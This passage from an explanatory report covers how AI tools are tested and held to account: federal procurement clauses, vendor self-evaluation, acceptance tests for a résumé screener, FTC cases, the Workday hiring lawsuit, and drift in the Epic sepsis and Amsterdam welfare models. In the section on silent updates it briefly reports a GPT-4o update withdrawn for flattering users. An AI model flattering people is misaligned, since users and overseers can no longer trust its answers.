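4. The contractor checks every year that the system still complies, and reports important updates.

The letter leaves the accuracy figure to be set for each purchase, which makes sense because the department buys many kinds of software. It also covers more kinds of bias than the executive order does. The attached contract clause requires contractors to look for "ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", so a language model that ranks applicants would need to be tested across demographic groups.

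The clause is less clear about who writes that test, because "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites" could mean either the contractor or the government. The letter applies only where AI is a predominant part of the purchase, and for now it excludes the companies that run the department's national laboratories.

Other agencies have their own versions. The Department of the Interior (2026) asks purchasing teams to consider whether vendors should disclose their use of AI, even in contracts that the department's AI policy doesn't cover. In *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, Harper (2026) reports that the Pentagon issued templates in October 2026 that its branches can adapt to the risk of each purchase.

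### Vendors that evaluate themselves

Under M-26-04, the company seeking the sale supplies most of the evidence. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that the memo doesn't mention independent evaluation of AI purchases, which an earlier OMB memo required. The new memo supplements the earlier one, so the requirement may still apply, but an officer working from the two lists would not see it. Hickok, who heads the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, adds that the memo doesn't specify how detailed a card must be, that complaints mostly go to the vendor, and that agencies have to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Most leading developers already had such contracts.

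The criticism about complaints is slightly overstated, because agencies must also set up a process for their own staff to report bad answers. The criticism about self-evaluation is harder to answer.

There is also a reasonable case for flexibility, because agencies often buy through resellers, who know only what the developer tells them. Uses also differ, and Vought gives the example of a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, where truthfulness matters more than political neutrality. Jose Arrieta, a former federal technology executive, told Federal News Network that the memo gives purchasing staff the backing to ask vendors harder questions, but he also asked how agencies could audit a model without an explicit audit policy.

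These arguments justify asking less of a reseller, but not excusing the developer, which can run the tests, from letting someone else repeat them.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, made its draft clause stricter between March and June 2026. The March draft required "commercial efforts" to make a model comply with the principles. The June revision required contractors to "ensure" compliance, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. A trade group replied that contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" when they deliver another company's model, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

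The final clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that it requires only "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, and mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles". As in the June draft, the government may run its own automated tests, which can cover bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content". That last phrase is undefined, so contractors can hardly prepare for a test of it. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, welcomed tests for bias but told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that she didn't know what the phrase meant.

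Federal staff can also test models on USAi, a platform run by GSA, before their agency decides what to buy. Bordoloi (2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* announces that the institute's AI centre will help with evaluation, and GSA expects this to include hands-on tests in real federal workflows. Such tests would answer much of Hickok's objection if agencies act on the results.

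### Questionnaires and pooled results

Private purchases are mostly confidential, but a company can borrow from the federal documents. The Energy Department's list for bidders, for example, would make a decent vendor questionnaire. The wording matters, because a vendor can answer many common questions with "yes":

| Easy to answer | Harder to answer without evidence |
|---|---|
| Have you tested the tool for bias? | How many qualified people from each group did you test, and how many did the tool pass? |
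| Is it accurate? | On which jobs or documents, in which version, and who decided the right answers? |
| Has anyone audited it? | Who paid the auditor, and can we read the full report? |
| Do you monitor it? | When did its results last get worse, and what did you do? |
| Do you use another company's model? | Which version, and can its developer change it without your consent? |

Even a frank vendor will often answer with results pooled from many customers. These can be useful for groups too small to study at one employer, but they may not describe any particular buyer. In this invented example, a large customer hides a serious gap at a small one:

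| | Men passed | Women passed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large customer | 2,000 of 4,000 | 2,000 of 4,000 | 1.00 |
| Small customer | 250 of 500 | 125 of 500 | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 2,250 of 4,500 | 2,125 of 4,500 | 0.94 |

Pooling customers' results can also create a gap that no single customer has. Suppose a warehouse company passes half of its 800 male applicants and half of its 200 female applicants, and an office employer passes a fifth of its 200 men and a fifth of its 800 women. The pooled pass rates are 44% for men and 26% for women, a ratio of 0.59.

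A buyer therefore can't tell from the pooled figure how the tool will treat its own applicants, or how its own cut-off score, job requirements and recruiters will affect the results. It can ask the vendor for anonymized results for each customer, or at least for the lowest ratio and the results of the customers most like itself, but it still needs a trial after that.

### A trial beside the existing process

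In a side-by-side trial, the tool processes the buyer's new cases while staff make the real decisions as before, without seeing its output. In hiring, for example, a bad tool can't prevent any applicant from getting an interview during the trial. The buyer also learns how well its current process performs, which is the fair standard for judging the tool because recruiters reject qualified people too.

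To judge both the tool and people's ordinary decisions, the buyer needs a reference set of correct answers, built as described earlier. The people who label it should not be the ones whose decisions are being tested. The buyer also has to set its pass marks before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to excuse the tool's mistakes.

### A worked acceptance test

Suppose another employer wants to use version 4.2 of the invented résumé screener for its own supervisor jobs. It agrees three rules with the provider:

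- the screener must pass at least 90% of qualified men and at least 90% of qualified women;
- the rate for qualified women must be no more than 5 percentage points below the rate for qualified men;
- the screener must pass at most 10% of unqualified men and at most 10% of unqualified women.

The employer wants to be 95% confident on each point, so the pass marks have to be stricter than the rules. With 300 qualified women, a screener whose true rate was exactly 90% would pass at least 270 more than half the time. It would pass at least 279 less than 5% of the time, so the employer sets the mark at 279. A screener with a true rate of 95% would reach that mark about 19 times out of 20. The stricter mark keeps bad tools from being accepted by luck, but a screener with a true rate of 92% would usually fail even though it meets the rule.

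For the gap, the employer adds a margin of error to the measured difference:

upper limit = (men's rate − women's rate) + 1.645 × standard error

The number 1.645 gives 95% confidence in one direction. If both true rates are 95% and each group has 300 qualified people, the margin is 2.9 points, so the measured gap can be at most about 2 points. The provider's own test had 120 qualified women, too few for a comparison this precise.

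If half of the men and 30% of the women who apply are qualified, finding 300 qualified men and 300 qualified women takes 600 male and 1,000 female applicants. If two recruiters each spend five minutes on every résumé, they will need about 270 hours in total. A small employer could add past applicants whose résumés the provider has never seen, or accept a wider gap and say so.

These are the results:

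| | Required of the screener | Screener | Existing process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified men passed | At least 279 of 300 | 288 (96%) | 264 (88%) |
| Qualified women passed | At least 279 of 300 | 279 (93%) | 252 (84%) |
| Gap between them | Upper limit of 5 points | 3 points, upper limit 6.1 | 4 points |
| Unqualified men passed | At most 21 of 300 | 15 (5%) | 30 (10%) |
| Unqualified women passed | At most 56 of 700 | 42 (6%) | 70 (10%) |
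| Impact ratio | Report only | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The screener fails because the employer can't rule out a gap of more than 5 points. The figures also fit a gap of zero, so they don't prove that the screener is biased against women.

The result is awkward because the screener did better than the existing process with both sexes. An employer that would have accepted an improvement should have made that the rule before the test. If it changes the rule now, the test no longer limits its decision.

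The employer can instead read the résumés of the 21 qualified women whom the screener rejected and look for a common cause. It could also ask the provider to lower the cut-off for everyone, which would pass more qualified people but also lead to some extra interviews. Either way, it has to test the changed version on new applicants, because it used the old ones to decide on the change.

The impact ratio had no pass mark because most of the gap between groups comes from their different base rates, which also produce a gap in the existing process. The employer's lawyers still need to see the ratio.

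The same method works for a document reader. The cases are then documents, and the groups might be customers who write in different languages.

### Contract terms

An acceptance test covers one version of a model, so the contract has to address later ones. The two federal clauses do this in different ways.

**Audit rights.** The Department of Energy can get summaries of the contractor's tests on request, while GSA can run its own tests on the model. A private buyer would want both rights, along with the raw counts and permission to show them to an outside auditor.

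**Notice of changes.** GSA's clause gives the contractor seven days to report a change that makes bias, safety or truthfulness materially worse. A contractor that doesn't retest its model may never notice such a change. The Energy Department requires advance notice of changes reasonably likely to affect the output, which is safer for the buyer. A right to keep the old version until the new one passes the acceptance test would be better still, though providers that run one shared service for all customers may refuse.

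**Who bears the loss.** An Energy Department contractor must fix problems at its own expense. If it misses the deadline, the department can withhold payment, suspend the tool and record the failure for future bids. If GSA terminates a contract for cause, it can charge the contractor for removing the model, up to 25% of the order's value. Federal News Network reported that in 2025 agencies could license leading models for $1 or less. At those prices, GSA could charge at most 25 cents on a $1 order, so the threat of losing future business matters far more than the money.

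A private employer's larger risk is a lawsuit from rejected applicants, so it may want the provider to promise to cover losses caused by the provider's own faults. Under Colorado's new law, the employer still couldn't pass on liability for its own discrimination.

GSA's clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, including ones that users accept with a click, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A small company that buys a standard subscription can rarely override the provider's terms. It may have to accept them or choose another provider, so its own trial of the product may be the only protection it can arrange.

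## How do regulators and courts test a company's claims?

An applicant rejected by a screening tool has no contract with the company that built it, and a small customer's contract may give it no right to see any tests. Regulators and courts can still examine a provider's claims, mainly under advertising and discrimination law. They look at whether the company had evidence for what it told customers in the first kind of case, and at what the tool did to people in the second.

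### Evidence before advertising

In the United States, a company must have evidence for a factual claim about its product before it makes the claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats such a claim as deceptive if the company had no reasonable basis for it, even if nobody has shown that it is false. The FTC can therefore challenge a claim such as "bias-free" without measuring the bias itself.

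IntelliVision sells facial-recognition software for home security systems. It claimed that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and worked with "zero gender or racial bias", and that it had trained the software on millions of faces. In December 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for the first two claims and that the third was untrue. IntelliVision had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and on variants it created from those images, which added no new people.

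No test could have supported the word "zero", because every measured difference has a margin of error.

IntelliVision settled, and the FTC's final order lets it claim that its software is accurate or unbiased only if it has and relies on "competent and reliable testing". The order also forbids the company to misrepresent how the software performs for different genders, ethnicities and skin tones. It doesn't stop IntelliVision from selling software with unequal error rates, as long as the company doesn't claim they are equal, though other laws may still apply.

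Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose text. Guessing would score about 50% if half the texts were AI-written. The company said it had developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned only to classify academic writing. That probably explains the low score. Even if the 98% figure was correct for academic papers, a customer checking a blog post could not rely on it.

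Workado also settled, in 2025. It may no longer claim that its tool is effective unless it has reliable evidence at the time it makes the claim. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports for four years. Each violation of such an order can cost up to $53,088.

IntelliVision and Workado both settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The FTC's commissioners voted 5–0 against IntelliVision under President Biden and 3–0 against Workado under President Trump, so this kind of enforcement seems to have support from both parties. But a company can avoid it by making vaguer claims. If Workado had called its detector "state-of-the-art" instead of "98% accurate", the FTC and customers would have had much less to test.

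The FTC has also acted against a deployer, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. It banned the company for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, alleging that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to customers in hundreds of stores.

### Two state settlements

State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer-protection laws. In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general's office concluded that this was probably inaccurate, which Pieces denied. The settlement requires the company to explain what its accuracy figures mean and how it calculates them. By the 3 / n rule of thumb, a tester would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to support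 the advertised rate.

Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student-loan company Earnest in July 2025. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its lending models for unequal effects. One model used the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college, which, according to the state, put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Texas had objected to a figure that Pieces published, but the Earnest case shows that a lender also takes a risk if it avoids testing so that it has nothing bad to disclose.

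### How a disparate-impact case proceeds

A disparate-impact case goes through the three steps described earlier: statistics, business necessity and a less discriminatory alternative. Suppose the invented résumé screener from the first example rejects a woman, and she sues the employer over its practice of rejecting everyone who scores below 70. The employer's records show that the screener passed 50% of 600 men and 32% of 400 women, an impact ratio of 0.64. The difference is nearly six times its standard error, so chance is an implausible explanation. Her statistics should come from the screening stage, because the final hiring figures also reflect interviews and other decisions.

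The screener's 95% agreement with recruiters would help the employer's defence only if the recruiters' requirements matter in the job. Better evidence would be that supervisors who met those requirements later did the work better than those who didn't.

If that defence succeeds, the applicant needs to identify an alternative that the employer refused to adopt. Suppose the written requirements include forklift experience, which more men have, but the employer teaches every new supervisor to drive a forklift. The employer would lose little or nothing by dropping the requirement, and the number of qualified men would rise from 300 to 330 and of qualified women from 120 to 160. A screener with the same error rates would then pass 54.5% of men and 41% of women, raising the impact ratio from 0.64 to 0.75.

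Each step requires data that the applicant doesn't have at the start. She can get it through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other, but she reaches that stage only if a judge considers her allegations plausible.

### Who still brings these cases

Federal agencies have moved away from disparate-impact cases. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to give low priority to enforcing this kind of liability. The moves against the federal hiring guidelines, described earlier, followed in 2026. Before this shift, the EEOC had backed the applicant in *Mobley v. Workday*, the main US lawsuit over AI hiring tools, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports.

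Applicants can still sue under the federal laws on race, sex, age and disability, but few have done so. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters story, cites experts who suggest that many applicants don't know when an employer uses AI and that suing over new technology is complicated.

States can also enforce their own discrimination laws, which may protect people outside the state. In June 2026, the judge in the Workday case ruled that applicants outside California could use that state's law, because Workday had allegedly taken part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. Workday had argued that the law did not cover people outside California who sought jobs in other states and countries. Law360 reports that the judge called this position "odd", since it would apparently subject the company to the laws of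 all 50 states and of countries around the world.

### Can a software vendor be liable?

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software, and that he was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied. Another was for a job much like the one he was already doing as a contractor for the same company.

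Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers in February 2023. Workday replied that it only sells software and that discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the first version of the lawsuit in January 2024. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let most of the second version proceed that July.

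Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not find candidates for employers. But federal law defines "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated part of their hiring to its software. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, she reasoned, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly did take part, by rejecting some candidates and recommending others.

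Lin also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor designs a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges and the employers who use it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employers would have to know about the design to be liable for intentional discrimination. In that situation, nobody would be liable for it unless the vendor was.

At this stage, a judge must assume that the applicant's factual allegations are true. Lin held only that the 100 rejections, their timing and the alleged bias in the training data made a disparate impact plausible. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is different from intending them.

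The rejections alone are weak evidence of bias. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports plaintiffs' figures that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If each application independently had that chance of an offer, 100 applications would all be rejected about once in 2,700 times. But one person's applications aren't independent, because a weakness in a résumé unrelated to race, age or disability could affect all of them.

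### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley's age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other people can choose to join. It covers applicants aged 40 and over whose applications have gone through Workday's AI features since September 2020. Workday objected that employers use the features differently and that applicants have different qualifications. In her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin replied that all the applicants shared the central issue of whether the recommendation system has a disparate impact on people over 40.

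The standard of proof for this was low, roughly whether the allegations were plausible, and the only direct result was a notice inviting applicants to join. The court later included people screened with features from HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024, and approved a plan for the notices in December 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. More than 15,000 people have joined.

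In September 2026, the plaintiffs also asked for nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. A class action usually covers everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out, so these classes could include millions of people who have never heard of the case. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective. The hearing on both requests is on 9 March 2027.

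Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. The three disputed features came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. Workday contends that no evidence shows its AI ever scored most of the people who joined the case. It also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

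A disparate-impact case over age requires a comparison of older and younger applicants. After more than three years, the plaintiffs' expert apparently hasn't made one, which is a serious gap if true.

Workday also points out, less convincingly, that plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Most applications end this way whether or not an employer uses AI, so the similarity is little evidence for or against bias. A more useful test would be whether the gap between older and younger applicants' pass rates is larger at employers that use the features than at those that don't.

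The age claim also has a legal weakness. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have held that the age-discrimination law allows disparate-impact claims by employees but not by job applicants. Lin disagreed with them in 2024, but a higher court could still overrule her.

Nobody has yet proved that Workday's tools discriminate. The company denies it.

### Why Workday's bias tests stayed secret

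The plaintiffs knew that Workday had tested for bias, because a public "AI Fact Sheet" mentioned it. They asked for the tests' data, code and results. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday could keep all three secret under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients for legal advice.

The privilege normally protects what people tell their lawyers, but not the underlying facts. The plaintiffs argued that test data and code were technical work even when a lawyer was involved. Beeler distinguished raw data from a lawyer's choices about what to test and how to analyse the data, because those choices can reveal the lawyer's thinking. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood list the facts that persuaded her: Workday's lawyers had curated the data, the tests were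 done for legal advice, and Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator.

She also rejected the argument that Workday had given up the privilege by publicising the tests, ruling that mentioning their existence outside court was not enough. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, an article by a law firm that defends employers, explains that Workday had not argued in the lawsuit that its tools were unbiased. If it uses favourable results to defend itself, it may have to produce the data behind them. Judge Lin let the privilege ruling stand in June.

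The plaintiffs had earlier asked for data on which groups the people in Workday's bias evaluation sets belonged to. Workday answered that "no such data exists", and Beeler accepted this in a discovery order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). This leaves open how the company could compare groups without that data.

The plaintiffs then needed applicants' records to run their own tests, but Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) attributes the refusal almost entirely to the wording of Workday's contracts, under which customers own their data. Lin sent back one question, whether having the records on its servers meant Workday possessed them, and in July the answer was no. Strydom's *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (2026) reports that the data are in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday's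 contracts bar it from accessing freely.

The plaintiffs can demand the records from each employer instead, but some of those they asked referred them to Workday. Suing the vendor of a widely used tool is less efficient when the plaintiffs have to collect evidence from hundreds of its customers.

Workday did have to produce reports on its own workforce, because it uses the same tools for its hiring. These reports may show what Workday knew about demographic differences. But they are a poor substitute for applicant data, and the yearly report to the EEOC doesn't record age.

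### What secret tests can prove

The ruling gives companies a reason to test for bias under their lawyers' direction. This has some value for applicants too, because a company can fix problems it finds in private tests, and it might not test at all if it feared having to hand the results to opponents.

But a secret test can't serve as public evidence. In June 2026, Workday told Reuters that it rigorously tests its products to "confirm our tools do not harm protected groups". Readers can't check the number of applicants, the measure or the result, and under the privilege ruling, the plaintiffs can't either. The statement may be true, but it is no more informative than the bad model-card entry in an earlier example.

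Houston Harbaugh advises companies to keep tests done to get legal advice separate from tests done for regulators. A company that does so can show buyers the tests done for regulators, but it can also choose which results they see, for instance by testing privately first and ordering a public test only once the private results look good. Buyers can limit this selection by running their own acceptance test or choosing the cases for the provider's test.

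Advertising law might put more pressure on companies to back up such statements than the discrimination case has. If the FTC asked a company to support a claim that its tests had found no harm, the company would presumably have to disclose some results or drop the claim.

If an employer relies on a vendor's bias tests and an applicant sues, the vendor may refuse to release the results because it controls the privilege. CDF Labor Law recommends that employers negotiate access to the results, and rights to their own applicant data and scores, before signing a contract. With that data, an employer could calculate selection rates itself even if the vendor kept its tests secret.

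### How bank supervisors examine models

Banks have had to explain their models to government examiners for much longer than hiring companies have. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced the guidance that banks had followed since 2011. The agencies are the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the main parts of a sound process, which for a credit model would go roughly like this:

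1. **Conceptual soundness.** Reviewers ask whether the design, data and assumptions make sense. A model built on existing customers may not suit people who have never borrowed before.
2. **Outcomes analysis.** They compare the model's predictions with what borrowers actually did.
3. **Monitoring.** They repeat the comparison as customers, products and the economy change, and adjust or rebuild the model if it gets worse.

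The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve describes as critical analysis by objective experts who can bring about changes. These experts may work for the bank. Even an accurate model can be risky if the bank misuses it, for example by approving mortgages with a model designed for credit cards.

Vendor models have to meet the same principles. KPMG advises banks to understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, and to keep comparing its predictions with outcomes. A bank that accepted a vendor's claim of "95% accuracy" without checking it against the bank's own loans would not meet those principles.

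Outcomes analysis can miss bias unless someone breaks the results down by group. In this invented example, a model predicts defaults on 5,000 loans:

| | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4,000 | 60 (1.5%) | 80 (2%) |
| Group B | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 20 (2%) |
| All | 5,000 | 100 (2%) | 100 (2%) |

The total is exactly right, so the model passes if the bank checks only the total. But the model rated group B as more than twice as risky as the other group, even though both groups defaulted at the same rate. If the bank sets interest rates by predicted risk, group B has been paying too much.

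US bank examiners are unlikely to look for this problem as a disparate-impact issue, because in July 2025 the OCC told its examiners to stop examining banks for disparate impact in lending. They can still look for intentional discrimination.

Despite its detail, the new guidance also sets no enforceable standards. FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that failure to follow it will not "alone" lead supervisors to criticize a bank. Under that wording, supervisors can presumably still object to the consequences of a bad model, such as heavy losses. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

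It excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them new and quickly changing. It therefore covers a statistical credit score but not a language model that answers borrowers' questions. In April, the agencies planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

The results of bank examinations are confidential, so customers don't see them. A lender can't use them in its advertising, and a rejected borrower who suspects bias has to get evidence from the bank some other way.

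## Why do models do worse in use than in testing?

A test result describes one version of a system, tried on certain people or documents and scored against certain answers. A model can do worse in use because any of these changed after launch, which engineers call drift, or because the test never resembled the real work. The second reason probably explains why Workado's text detector, advertised as 98% accurate, was only 53% accurate on general text.

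### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection and a leading cause of death in US hospitals. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells patient record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

The usual measure for such a model is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*.

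Andrew Wong and others evaluated the model at the University of Michigan and published much worse figures in 2021. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports an AUROC of 0.63, a true positive rate of 33% and a precision of 12% from their study. For every 100 patients with sepsis, the model flagged 33 of them and about 240 patients without it.

Epic replied that the researchers had tested a hypothetical setup and skipped the tuning a hospital should do first. This is a fair point about the last two figures, which depend on the alert threshold, but it doesn't explain the first figure, the AUROC, which takes every threshold into account. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that hospitals could not retrain the model because its coefficients were fixed.

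Later studies mostly supported the Michigan result. The meta-analysis combined three of them, covering 922,754 cases, and found an AUROC of 0.65. Results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUROCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. For comparison, they set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it scored.

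| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because they came too early to score reliably | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time the results supported Epic's reported figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. But 74% to 87% of alerts were still false, depending on the site. In August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version, compared with 95 using the new one.

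### Where the gap comes from

A model can do worse when the people it is used on differ from the people in its training data. The new sepsis model did worse in Michigan and Oregon, where all the patients were in specialist centres. Wong and colleagues think this is partly because sepsis that begins in hospital is harder to predict than sepsis that patients arrive with.

A different base rate can change precision even if the model works equally well on everyone. At MetroHealth, 1.8% of the visits tested involved sepsis, and the model flagged 60% of those and 4% of the others. If it kept the same two rates in Oregon, where 6.4% of visits involved sepsis, its precision would be about 50% instead of 20%. When a model is sold, precision more often falls, because the provider tested it on a population with many positive cases and the customer has few.

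Some test questions may have been in a language model's training data. Suppose 20% of them were, and the model answers all of those correctly but only 70% of new questions. It will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76% on the test, but it will answer only 70% of a company's new questions correctly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares developers who train a model for a benchmark to teachers who coach students for a university entrance exam.

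A model's inputs can also give away the answer. Epic's first model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, but a doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already. A test could therefore count an alert as a success even if it came too late to be of use to the doctor. When the researchers excluded scores from after staff had acted, only the second version of the model still performed reasonably well.

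**The label may be a poor substitute for what matters.** Researchers can't directly label who had sepsis in thousands of old files, so they use a substitute. Wong and colleagues list the use of nonclinical labels instead of medical criteria among the likely reasons for the first model's poor results. Their own study used medical criteria that require a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated therefore counts as healthy, and if the model also missed it, the test counts the model as correct. In hiring, a manager's rating of new employees is a similar substitute for how well they work.

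Measured precision also depends on what counts as one prediction. At Michigan, it was 13% when the researchers evaluated each hospital visit once, but 2% when they treated every score from the model as a prediction about the next four hours.

**Users may ignore the output or trust it too much.** At Michigan, sepsis followed in only 13% of visits with an alert, or about one in eight, so staff may start to dismiss alerts. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate.

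Staff who rely on the model can also miss sepsis cases. Out of 100 cases at Michigan, 30 came in the first hour, before a blood count was available, and Epic advises against using scores from that period. The model caught 60% of the other 70, or 42. A nurse who assumed that patients without an alert didn't have sepsis would be wrong about the other 58 of the 100.

Reaching the same 60% required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, the same software would have missed more cases there. An employer that copies another customer's threshold takes the same risk.

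**Silent updates.** A provider that hosts a model can replace it without changing the product's name. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. OpenAI said its pre-release tests had generally looked good.

Even an announced update can make a customer's own test out of date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the new models as faster, cheaper and clearer than their predecessors. An employer that uses Fable to rank applicants still has to check whether the new version ranks them the same way.

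### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried harder than most organisations to avoid these problems. In 2019, it began designing Smart Check, a model to select which welfare applications investigators should examine for errors or fraud. Investigators can check bank statements and visit applicants' homes, and they find nothing wrong in more than half of cases. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and to choose them more accurately and without bias.

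Amsterdam's welfare model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. The city left out sex, nationality and age. It consulted Deloitte and several public bodies, which approved. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates, which it also consulted, asked it to stop. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project in detail.

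The first version was biased anyway. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical part of the same journalistic investigation, gives these results:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
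| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the last measure and harder on non-Dutch applicants by the others. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

To remove the bias, the city reweighted the training data. Suppose that 60 of 100 past cases with non-Western applicants and 45 of 100 with Western applicants had deserved investigation. Weighting each of the 60 by 0.875 and each of the 45 by about 1.17 makes them count as 52.5 cases in each group. Adjusting the weights of the other cases in the opposite direction keeps each group's total at 100. In the reweighted data, facts that correlate with nationality are weaker predictors of an error.

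The city's correction for nationality made wrong flags about equally common for Western and non-Western applicants when tested on past applications. Internal tests also showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. But the city did not correct for other characteristics, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

In a mid-2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was barely better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others, the reverse of its original bias.

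The extra flags probably came from a population difference. More than half of the training cases carried the label "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data gives scores that are too high for ordinary applicants. The standard correction is

true odds = model's odds × (odds in the real population / odds in the training data)

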